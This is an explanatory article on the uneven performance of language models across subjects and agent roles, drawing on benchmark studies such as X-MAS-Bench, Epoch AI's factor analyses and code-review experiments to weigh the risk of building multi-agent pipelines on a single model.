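# How one language model's performance varies across tasks and agent roles, and the risk of building a system on a single model

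## What does it mean for a model to be uneven, and for a system to depend on one model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can translate a letter, write software or summarise a company's accounts. No model does all of this equally well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in an image. Unevenness is this variation in one model's performance across subjects or jobs, which much of the literature calls "jaggedness".

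Unevenness matters in practice because developers now build systems from several copies of one model, each with its own job. A weakness in the model can then appear in several parts of the system at once, and the copy assigned to catch mistakes may be prone to the same ones.

### Models, agents and pipelines

A prompt is the text that a person or another program sends to a model. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which Bengio and colleagues define as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. A finance benchmark might contain several hundred questions about company accounts, each with a known answer, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Two models with the same score can get quite different questions wrong.

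"Agent" has no widely accepted definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for an AI that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for engineers, defines an agent by its parts: a model, the tools it can use (such as a database or web search) and a set of instructions. Research on multi-agent systems often uses the term even more loosely, counting a single call to a model as an agent if the call has its own role. OpenAI's definition is the most useful here because it treats the model as one replaceable component. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions.

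In a multi-agent pipeline, several model calls, each with its own function, pass work to one another. OpenAI advises developers to get as much as they can out of a single agent first, and to split the work when the instructions grow too tangled or the tools overlap. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists agents checking one another's work among the benefits that researchers expect from teams, and describes frameworks that assign agents office roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer.

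Suppose an investment firm wants a report on whether a manufacturer can repay its debts. A planner breaks the assignment into questions: how much the company owes, when the debts fall due, and how much cash the business brings in. Two answerers separately use the company's filings to answer every question. A reviewer checks their answers and corrects any errors it finds. A combiner merges the results into one report. Finance is a realistic setting. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers about the agent systems they had in use or in pilot, and 44% of the 69 systems with a stated field served finance and banking.

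Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-MAS*, a study of how well different models do such jobs, sorted the work into five agent functions:

- Answering is producing an answer to a question from scratch.
- Revising is taking an existing answer, which may be flawed, and producing a corrected one.
- Combining, which the study calls aggregation, is merging several candidate answers into a single better one.
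- Planning is splitting a task into parts and deciding which agent does what, and in which order.
- Evaluating is judging whether an answer from another agent is correct.

The reviewer in the example performs two of these functions, evaluating and then revising. They are worth distinguishing because a model may notice that a debt figure looks wrong without being able to supply the right one.

If all five agents run on the same model, the system is a single-model pipeline, which most papers call "homogeneous". If they run on different models, it is a mixed-model, or "heterogeneous", pipeline.

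### Domains, functions and repeated runs

A model can seem good one day and bad the next for any of three reasons. The subject of the task, which researchers call its domain, may have changed, for instance from coding to medicine. The model's job may have changed, for instance from answering questions to planning. Or the model may have given a different answer to the same prompt.

In tests by Ye and colleagues, one small model's performance varied with both domain and function. Qwen2.5-7B ranked first among the ordinary chat models at revising answers to coding problems. It fell to the middle of the field when the domain changed to medicine, and also when the function changed to planning solutions to coding problems. A developer who knew only that the model was "good at code" would have overestimated its ability to plan those solutions.

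Variation between runs instead arises because a model usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce a correct answer on one run and an incorrect one on the next. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a guide for developers, warns that agents may be unpredictable for this reason. Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which a model gets the same result when it repeats a task.

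An average score can hide which of these problems a model has. Two models could both score 60% on a hundred accounting questions, with one getting the same sixty right every time and the other having a 60% chance on each question, each time it tries. Taking the majority answer over repeated tries would leave the first model at 60%, however many tries it had. With eleven tries per question, the second model would rise to about 75%, provided that its errors on separate tries are independent.

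So repetition can help with inconsistency but not with a fixed weakness. The word "reliability" tends to blur this distinction. Bengio and colleagues define it as consistently performing the intended function, which requires a system to be both repeatable and right. The steady model in the example gives the same answers every time, but it always gets the same forty questions wrong.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

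The observation is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Later writers named this Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled complex language tasks but struggled with simple arithmetic, and then to the study that gave the phenomenon its current name.

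That study began to circulate as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On a set of 18 product-development tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished about a quarter faster and produced better results. The consultants without AI did better on a brand-strategy case that required them to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received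 the introduction.

Dell'Acqua's team pictured an irregular frontier. Tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, and the person can't tell from a task's appearance which side it is on.

The experiment measured people working with a model, so part of the drop reflects consultants who trusted a plausible analysis too much. Because the researchers picked the brand-strategy case expecting GPT-4 to fail at it, the study shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. GPT-4 is now several generations old and the figures are dated, but Bengio and colleagues still described the leading systems as "jagged" in February 2026.

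Morris and colleagues point out that people are uneven too, so they propose calling a model jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. That definition is useful for judging whether a model will surprise its users. For someone building a pipeline, the spread in the model's performance across tasks matters more, because a model that plans poorly spoils the report whether or not people also find planning hard.

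### Why developers put every agent on one model

Ye and colleagues observed in 2025 that most multi-agent frameworks in the research literature ran all their agents on a single model. Systems deployed by companies seem more mixed. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 41% used one model and 59% used several, though the survey had answers for only 22 systems. Teams used several models because they sent easy subtasks to a cheaper model, added a speech model to a voice service, paired a chemistry model with a general one, or kept an old model running because a newer one broke their software. The study does not list giving the reviewer a different model so that it would catch other errors. A system with several models can therefore still run its answerers and its reviewer on the same one.

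Contracts are one likely reason to stay with a single supplier. Among the systems in the survey, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data, and teams told interviewers that they protected it through agreements forbidding the model provider to train on it. Pan and colleagues do not report that these agreements keep any team on one model, but adding a second provider means negotiating a second agreement. A team that stays with one provider can usually still use several models, because most providers sell more than one.

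Prompts probably matter more. People wrote the prompts for 79% of the deployed systems by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and some of these prompts ran past 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Over time, such prompts and the tests around them come to fit the model they were written for. OpenAI tells developers not to "just swap out the model name", because different kinds of model respond best to different prompts. A team trying three models in each of the five jobs in the financial example has fifteen prompts to tune instead of five.

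Developers also value predictable behaviour. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed deliberately traded some capability for control, and 68% of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Engineers who have spent months learning how one model formats a table or misreads an instruction have reason to be wary of learning another model's quirks.

Developers may also use one model throughout a system because they want the strongest model in every job. OpenAI recommends building a prototype this way, then trying smaller models to save time and money. Several of the teams interviewed saw little need to switch to smaller models, because the model cost so little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. Their choice is sensible if one model is best at every job and each job is considered separately. But the model that ranks highest overall may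 not be the best at every job, and considering each job separately ignores how the agents fail in combination.

### Two ways for the financial report to go wrong

Suppose the firm's chosen model reads filings very well but plans badly. The planner's list of questions omits whether the manufacturer has guaranteed another company's debts. The answerers answer every question on the list correctly, so the reviewer finds no errors, and the combiner writes a clear report that overstates the manufacturer's ability to repay. A benchmark of financial questions would not have revealed this weakness, since it tests answering, not planning. The firm needs a better planner, because different models in the other four positions would not necessarily have helped if their instructions were to work from the list.

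Now suppose the plan is sound. The manufacturer sold a factory last year, and its filing includes the gain in income. One answerer counts this one-off gain as regular earnings. The other answerer, which runs on the same model and reads the same filing, does the same. To check the figure, the reviewer has to make the same judgment, and it also counts the gain as regular earnings. The combiner then receives two matching answers and an approval, which look like three opinions but may provide little more evidence than one.

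Ye and colleagues make this argument about factual errors: agents on the same model are unlikely to correct a mistake that is fundamental to the model. They give this as a reason for their study, and experiments are needed to show how often it happens. Suppose the answerers get ten figures in a hundred wrong, and the reviewer in general misses one error in ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to which figures the answerers get wrong, about one wrong figure reaches the report. If it misses exactly the errors that the answerers make, all ten do. Engineers call it correlated failure when components fail on the same inputs more often than their separate failure rates would predict.

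A reviewer can also make mistakes by being agreeable. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe errors that spread between agents through their messages, and agents that reinforce a wrong conclusion by deferring to each other. A reviewer on a different model could still defer to a confident answerer, so mixing models does not fully protect a system.

The weak planner and the reviewer that shares the answering model's mistakes need different fixes, and the fixes can conflict. If the firm's model is the best available at both answering and evaluating, its unevenness is no reason to replace the reviewer, but the shared mistakes might be. A reviewer with a lower average score could catch more of the errors that reach it, provided it makes different mistakes from the answering model.

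## How much does one model's performance differ from one kind of task to another?

The differences are large, even in the newest models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer to do everyday tasks. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best computer-use model in the world, so the lower score probably reflects a limit of the whole field rather than one company's neglect.

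Such percentages are hard to compare across tasks, because they depend on how hard each test was made. The same model might have scored 40% on a harder mathematics test. It is more informative to compare jobs that the same people would otherwise do, or to look at questions that nearly everyone finds easy.

### Research work and easy questions

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to agents, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often those agents finished a task without human help. From 1 August to 18 October 2026, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, for signs of trouble, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Task length seems to have mattered less. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives October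 success rates of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures cover all of a company's agents, which probably ran on more than one model over those eleven weeks. The researchers also chose what to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could distort its comparison of October with March. The same problem could affect a comparison between jobs. If researchers delegated only the serving-code problems they had already failed to solve, 25% would understate what the agents can do. Still, delegation would have to be very selective to create a gap of 54 percentage points.

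In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for failures by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the top five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

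The drop from about 97% to 86% is a problem of consistency. The mistakes were unevenly spread across subjects, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, so a developer can't rely on more computation to fix this weakness.

Kelly and colleagues can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because they kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a person. The 73% also depends on how many picture questions they wrote. But the five best models, which were newer than those used to select the questions, still got some of the picture questions wrong.

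The contrast was starker a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares a gold-medal score by Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results from ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks. The best model on ClockBench read 50.1% of the clocks correctly, while people read 90.1% correctly. The two results may come from different models, so they describe the field in 2025 more than any one model.

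### The leading model changes with the task

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has found that models are strong in different areas. Unlike a weakness that every model shares, these differences give a developer a reason to prefer one model to another.

Artificial Analysis's best-known product is its Intelligence Index, which gives each model a single score. The current version weights four areas equally: office-style knowledge work, coding, science, and a general area covering factual recall and difficult exam questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An average like this can hide a serious weakness. A model that trails its rival by 20 points in coding but leads by 7 points in each of the other three areas finishes slightly ahead.

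The top-ranked model in late October 2026 had a milder version of that problem. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's model first overall, with 59 points, and first in four of the nine tests. On a separate index of coding agents, it scored 59 and came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 62. It did worse on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, where the models ahead of it included Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored only 46 on the overall index.

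AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Kimi was rated 1678 and Gemini 1609, which on the usual Elo scale means Kimi would win about 60% of direct comparisons. Kimi stood 13 points below Gemini in the overall ranking, so a firm that used that ranking to choose between them for this kind of assignment would have passed over the better model.

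Even "knowledge work" is too broad a category for choosing a model. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis counts in the same quarter of the index as AA-Briefcase.

Three weeks later, two newer models had split many of the first places between them. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall and in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra led in carrying out scientific research tasks at a computer terminal, in building interactive 3D scenes, and in a trial robotics test of planning and acting in the physical world. Some of these leads were narrow, such as 79 to 75 on the robotics test. The top place on the overall index also changed hands quickly, from Claude Opus 5.5 on 27 October to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 November.

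### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The leading models differ most in what they do when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, on which a model may decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

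In October, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model. The rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A model can know a lot and still have a high rate. Out of a hundred questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right, gives about five wrong answers and declines the remaining 37. A model that also got 58 right but had a rate of 50% would give 21 wrong answers. In the financial pipeline described earlier, the reviewer can see when a debt figure is missing but can't tell a guessed figure from the others by looking at it.

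### The evidence for one general ability

In larger collections of scores, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. This suggests that a model's skills are more closely related than these comparisons might imply.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, measured this with rank correlation, which compares how two benchmarks order the same models from best to worst. A value of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. As a rough guide, at that correlation, if one of two randomly chosen models is ahead on one benchmark, it has about a 77% chance of being ahead on the other.

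Subject made surprisingly little difference. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The analysis notes under Epoch AI's chart give these two figures the other way round and count 15 benchmarks. The figures here follow its summary.)

A second method, principal component analysis, uses all the benchmarks together. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It gives each benchmark a weight, multiplies each model's scores by those weights and adds up the results, so that each model gets one number. The first component is the set of weights for which this number accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. The second is the set that best accounts for the variation left over, and so on. The first component would account for nearly all the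 variation if the benchmarks all measured one skill, and no component would account for much if they measured unrelated skills.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles an ordinary average, and a model scores high on it by being good at most things. Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

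The second component was much smaller. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for instance by operating a computer, and negative weights to two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A high score therefore indicates a model that is good at agentic work but weaker at vision and mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025. The five lowest-scoring models all came from OpenAI.

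Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random tables of the same shape to see whether such a component means anything. The second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce, and the remaining ones looked like noise. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than it is.

The profile of strengths called Claudiness has since changed. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was advertising its model's computer use, and a Claude model led the physics reasoning test. A developer who chose a model in 2025 for its maker's known strengths would need to check whether those strengths still hold.

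### Why pooling old and new models raises the correlations

Correlations of this kind come partly from progress over time. Suppose developers release three models a year for three years. Within each year, the models' ranking on coding is the reverse of their ranking on medicine, but every model is better at both subjects than any model from the year before.

Within any single year, the rank correlation between coding and medicine is −1. With all nine models in one list, it is 0.80, higher than the median Epoch AI found. The pooled figure is correct, but it mostly reflects that newer models are better than older ones, so it would mislead someone choosing among this year's three models.

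Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for their ranking to differ from one test to another.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. He used the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and short programming problems. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores. For each benchmark, he then fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component accounted for 77% of the variation in these adjusted scores.

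So the general factor is not just an effect of age. A model that does better than expected for its age in one of these subjects usually does so in the others. Because progress doesn't follow a straight line, the adjustment probably didn't remove all of the effect of time, but what remains is very unlikely to explain all of the 77%.

The figure is higher than Epoch AI's "about half" even after the correction, most likely because the five benchmarks are more alike than Epoch's. All five use text, and none requires a model to interpret an image or operate a computer. Adding tests of those abilities gives models more ways to differ.

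Krakauer also looked for smaller groups of tasks beneath the general factor. With the first component removed, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programs (0.53). Correlations between the two groups were negative, reaching −0.80 for school arithmetic and graduate science.

The negative correlations mostly result from arithmetic rather than trade-offs. Once the general factor is removed, what remains of each model's five scores must roughly cancel out, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit elsewhere. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The groupings are more informative because arithmetic doesn't determine which benchmarks pair up. However, the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 among models released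 from March 2023 to March 2024 to 0.13 among those released in the following six months.

Krakauer's title refers to a possible decline in the general factor. On four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% among the models of 2023 and early 2024, 80% among those of mid-2024, and 64% among later ones, from the period when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. If the decline is real, models are becoming more specialised. But the last group contains four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

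### How a general factor and an uneven model can coexist

A dominant general factor does not mean that any one model is equally good at everything. These invented scores show why:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 50% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and a single component accounts for all the variation between them. Yet every model is 40 points worse at clocks than at mathematics. Principal component analysis can't detect this gap because it starts by subtracting the average of each column, which removes any weakness common to all the models.

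A developer building a pipeline needs to know whether other models share a weakness. If one model reads clocks badly and another reads them well, the developer can switch models. If every available model reads them badly, the developer has to find a tool for the job, give it to a person, or design the system to avoid it.

The professional benchmarks in Stanford HAI's report look more like the invented table. Scores on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law ranged from 60% to 90%, while the gap between the top 15 models on a given test was as small as 3 points. On AA-Briefcase, by contrast, Kimi outscored Gemini 4 Carbon, so switching from Gemini to Kimi would have helped.

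General ability is also more useful for telling a leading model from a two-year-old model or a small, cheap one than for choosing among the leaders, which by definition have similar general scores. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 59. The two models differ far more on particular tests and in how readily they guess.

A developer could therefore use an overall index to shortlist models, then test them on the actual work in each role they might fill.

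### What causes the general factor, and the gaps

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why so much of the variation falls along one dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability.

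A model with one general ability and a model with many overlapping skills would produce roughly the same table of scores. Psychologists have had this problem with human intelligence tests for more than a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence explains this. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores can also correlate without any general ability, if each test draws on many small skills and any two tests share some of them.

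Thomson's idea suggests something between Epoch AI's two worlds. Practice at coding might improve some skills also used in medicine, such as following a long chain of conditions, but not others. Language models also learn from much of the same text, and developers tune them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Either of these could make scores rise together even if no single ability underlies them.

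The history of training gives some support to both views. Epoch AI points out that early language models, trained simply to predict the next piece of text on largely unselected web pages, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Nobody had to build each skill separately, which fits the deep world. AlphaGo fits the other view, since it beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

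Recent practice gives some support to the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its 2024 and 2025 models were excellent at agentic coding but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers now spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, in which a model practises a kind of task and receives a reward when it succeeds. Spending separately on each industry would be odd if one general ability determined performance on every task. Epoch AI considers this spending better evidence than Claudiness, but not proof, because practice in one industry could turn out to help in many others.

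Individual releases are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored two points higher than its predecessor on the coding index and no higher on the general one. This fits the view that the abilities are separate, though two points is a small difference. Gemini 4 Carbon improved on Gemini 4 Argon in coding, knowledge work and factual accuracy, which could reflect either greater general ability or separate gains. However, its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. Greater general ability evidently doesn't bring restraint, perhaps because restraint depends partly on how developers choose to make a model behave.

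A direct test would give one of two copies of a model extra training in coding, then compare the copies on law, medicine and images. In a deep world the extra training would raise all three scores, and in a contingent world it would raise none. A mixed result, with law improving and images unchanged, would favour something like Thomson's account. Epoch AI suggests that outsiders, without training a model, could find a benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether its scores follow the general factor. It is hard to know what counts as unusual, because developers don't publish everything their models were trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the sample towards surprising results.

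The answer affects how much a developer can expect to gain by waiting for a newer model. In a deep world, a model that reads filings well but misreads charts should improve at both with the next release. In a contingent world, it will improve at charts only if someone has paid for that training, and models could stay weak at a specialised task with few customers for several generations, even as they improve at other tasks.

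## Is a model that answers well also good at planning, revising, combining and judging?

Models that answer well are usually also better than other models at revising and judging answers, although even good judges can miss most of the errors they are shown. Planning is less predictable, and some of the strongest answerers are worse than much smaller models at assigning work to other agents.

The broadest comparison is X-MAS-Bench, a set of tests that Ye and colleagues built around the five agent functions described earlier. They tested 27 models on all five functions in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance, using questions from 21 existing test sets, and collected more than 1.7 million results. Twenty were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The newest models tested are from early 2025, so the scores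 are out of date, but none of the 2026 studies discussed below covers all five functions.

### How X-MAS-Bench separates the jobs

In a working pipeline, each agent's result depends on what the others pass to it. A reviser that receives good drafts can look better than one that receives bad drafts, even if it is worse at revising. Ye and colleagues therefore kept everything fixed except the model under test.

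For answering, the model gets only the question. For revising, every model gets the same question and the same draft answer, written in advance by one fixed model, and must return a complete answer of its own. For combining, every model gets the same three candidate answers in the same order. All three tasks are scored by the share of final answers that match the known answers. For evaluating, every model again gets the same question and draft but must only decide whether the draft is correct, and the score is the share of correct judgments.

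Planning is harder to score because two quite different plans can both work, so there is no answer key. The model under test writes a list of roles and the order in which they should act. A program extracts the list, a fixed team of models fills the roles, and the planner's score is the share of questions the team answers correctly.

The team's final score is a reasonable but blunt proxy for the quality of a plan. A good plan scores nothing if the team can't carry it out, and a careless plan scores well if the team would have solved the question anyway. Both effects shrink the differences between planners' scores. A sensible plan may also fail because it is in a format the program can't read.

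### Who won

The table lists the best chat model for each function in three of the five domains. The figure in brackets is its lead over second place, in percentage points. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Qwen models come from Alibaba, Llama models come from Meta, and OpenBioLLM is a version of Llama adapted to medicine.

| Function | Mathematics | Coding | Medicine |
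|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Qwen2.5-32B, 69.2 (0.4) | Qwen2.5-32B, 80.3 (3.2) | Qwen2.5-72B, 70.4 (0.7) |
| Revising | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen2.5-14B, 68.4 (tie) | Qwen2.5-7B, 79.2 (1.5) | Llama-3.1-70B, 71.0 (1.7) |
| Combining | Llama-3.1-70B, 77.4 (0.3) | Qwen2.5-72B, 85.5 (5.3) | OpenBioLLM-70B, 73.4 (0.7) |
| Planning | Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, 65.0 (tie) | Llama-3.1-70B, 71.0 (0.5) | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 65.4 (0.1) |
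| Evaluating | Qwen2.5-32B, 79.0 (0.9) | Qwen2.5-14B, 55.4 (0.7) | Llama-3.1-70B, 70.5 (1.1) |

Ye and colleagues conclude that no single model excels everywhere, and that small models sometimes beat large ones. Their clearest example is revising code, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.2 and Qwen2.5-72B, ten times its size, scored 77.3.

Scores in different rows are not on the same scale. For code, the best planner scored 71.0 and the best answerer 80.3, but the planner's score depends on how well the fixed team writes code. Combining looks easier than answering, probably because the model starts with three attempts at the problem, any of which may already be right.

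### Why 55% at judging can't be compared with 80% at answering

The largest mismatch is in coding, where the highest chat-model score was 80.3 for answering but only 55.4 for evaluating. These scores can't be compared directly, because random guessing would almost never produce a working program but would get half of the verdicts right. The evaluating score is therefore close to chance, while the answering score is far above it.

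A judge that approves every draft scores the share of drafts that are correct, so 50% is not always the right baseline. If 75% of the mathematics drafts and 55% of the code drafts were correct, that judge would score 75 and 55. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.1 at judging mathematics and 55.4 at judging code. Without knowing the share of correct drafts in each domain, we cannot tell how much of that 23-point difference reflects the model's skill.

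Even so, the best chat model judged only about 55% of the code drafts correctly, which makes it a poor filter. The best reasoning model did little better, at 56.2%. Either judging code by reading it was hard for that whole generation of models, or the fixed set of drafts contained unusually subtle errors.

An overall score can hide a model's weakness at spotting errors, as a newer test shows. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether reviewers' comments on proposed software changes were technically sound. GLM-5.3, the strongest general-purpose model tested, judged 70.5% of the comments correctly. It accepted 98.7% of the sound comments but caught only 20.8% of the unsound ones. Because about 64% of the comments were sound, approving all of them would have scored only 7 points less.

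A smaller model that the team trained for this one job caught 37.7% of the unsound comments, so training can improve this skill. The researchers made most of the unsound comments by taking a correct comment and reversing its meaning, changing the piece of code it named, or attaching it to the wrong place. Catch rates could be different for the mistakes that reviewers naturally make. Still, the 20.8% figure matters most for a pipeline, because the reviewer is there to catch errors.

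### How many of the leads are real?

Any score on a sample of questions is partly luck. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Ye and colleagues used at most 500 questions from nearly every test set. An accuracy of 70% measured on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Pooling five such sets, for 2,500 questions in total, reduces it to 0.9.

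When two models answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between their scores, so the uncertainty in the gap comes from the questions that only one model gets right. If those make up a fifth of 2,500 questions, the standard error of the gap is again about 0.9 points. A gap usually needs to be about twice its standard error before it is worth believing, which here means about 1.8 points.

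Most of the leads in X-MAS-Bench are smaller than that. Across the 25 combinations of function and domain, the top chat model led by less than 1 point in 14 and tied in three. Only three leads exceeded 2 points: 3.2 for answering coding questions, 3.0 for answering finance questions and 5.3 for combining code.

The calculation also somewhat understates the noise, because some test sets are small and others overlap. The mathematics domain includes a competition with only 30 problems, and two of the coding test sets reuse the problems from two others but check the answers more strictly. With 1,200 distinct coding problems, the standard error of a gap would be about 1.3 points. Ye and colleagues' tables also give some indication of the noise. They list Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score for planning in science as 55.5 in the ranking of chat models and 56.1 in the ranking of all models. This discrepancy,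 whatever its cause, is three times as large as the lead that put the model first.

So the small model's 1.9-point lead at revising code is at best weak evidence that it is better at the job. With 20 chat models and 25 combinations, there are thousands of pairs to compare, and a few smaller models would lead by that much even if the larger model in each pair were always slightly better. A safer conclusion is that the 7-billion-parameter model revised code about as well as the 72-billion-parameter one, which is still useful to a developer who pays for each call.

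The same reasoning weakens the evidence that no model excels at everything. Nine models each rank first on at least one of the 25 lists, but even if one model were truly half a point better than the rest at every task, others would still rank first on many lists by chance.

Some differences are too large for this explanation. Qwen2.5-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B by 3.2 points at answering coding questions, but it didn't make the top three at combining answers to them, which puts it at least 7.1 points behind the larger model. The order of the two models reversed when only the function changed, and by margins that chance would rarely produce. An earlier example is WizardLM, which Aratchige and Ilmini (2025) describe in *LLMs Working in Harmony*, a survey of multi-agent systems, as good at proposing answers but poor at merging them.

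Reasoning models took 17 of the 20 first places in answering, revising, combining and evaluating, some by wide margins. In answering mathematics questions, the best reasoning model scored 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the best chat model. But no reasoning model ranked in the top three for planning in any domain. They may have planned badly, or they may have been worse at keeping to the format that the program could read.

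Still, a developer in 2025 could have done well with very few models. Qwen2.5-32B was among the top three chat models in 14 of the 25 combinations, Qwen2.5-72B in 12 and Llama-3.1-70B in 11. At least one of them was in the top three for everything except combining answers about finance. The risk of using only one of them came more from occasional large performance gaps, like Qwen2.5-32B's at combining code, than from the many small ones.

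### Reviewing, judging and using tools in 2026

Studies of newer models mostly find that the model that answers better also reviews better. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and it returned a final program.

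| Drafts by | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the better writer and got better results reviewing either model's drafts. Its advantage as a reviewer is statistically solid on its own drafts but amounts to six problems on GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts worse overall, breaking 13 working programs and repairing three.

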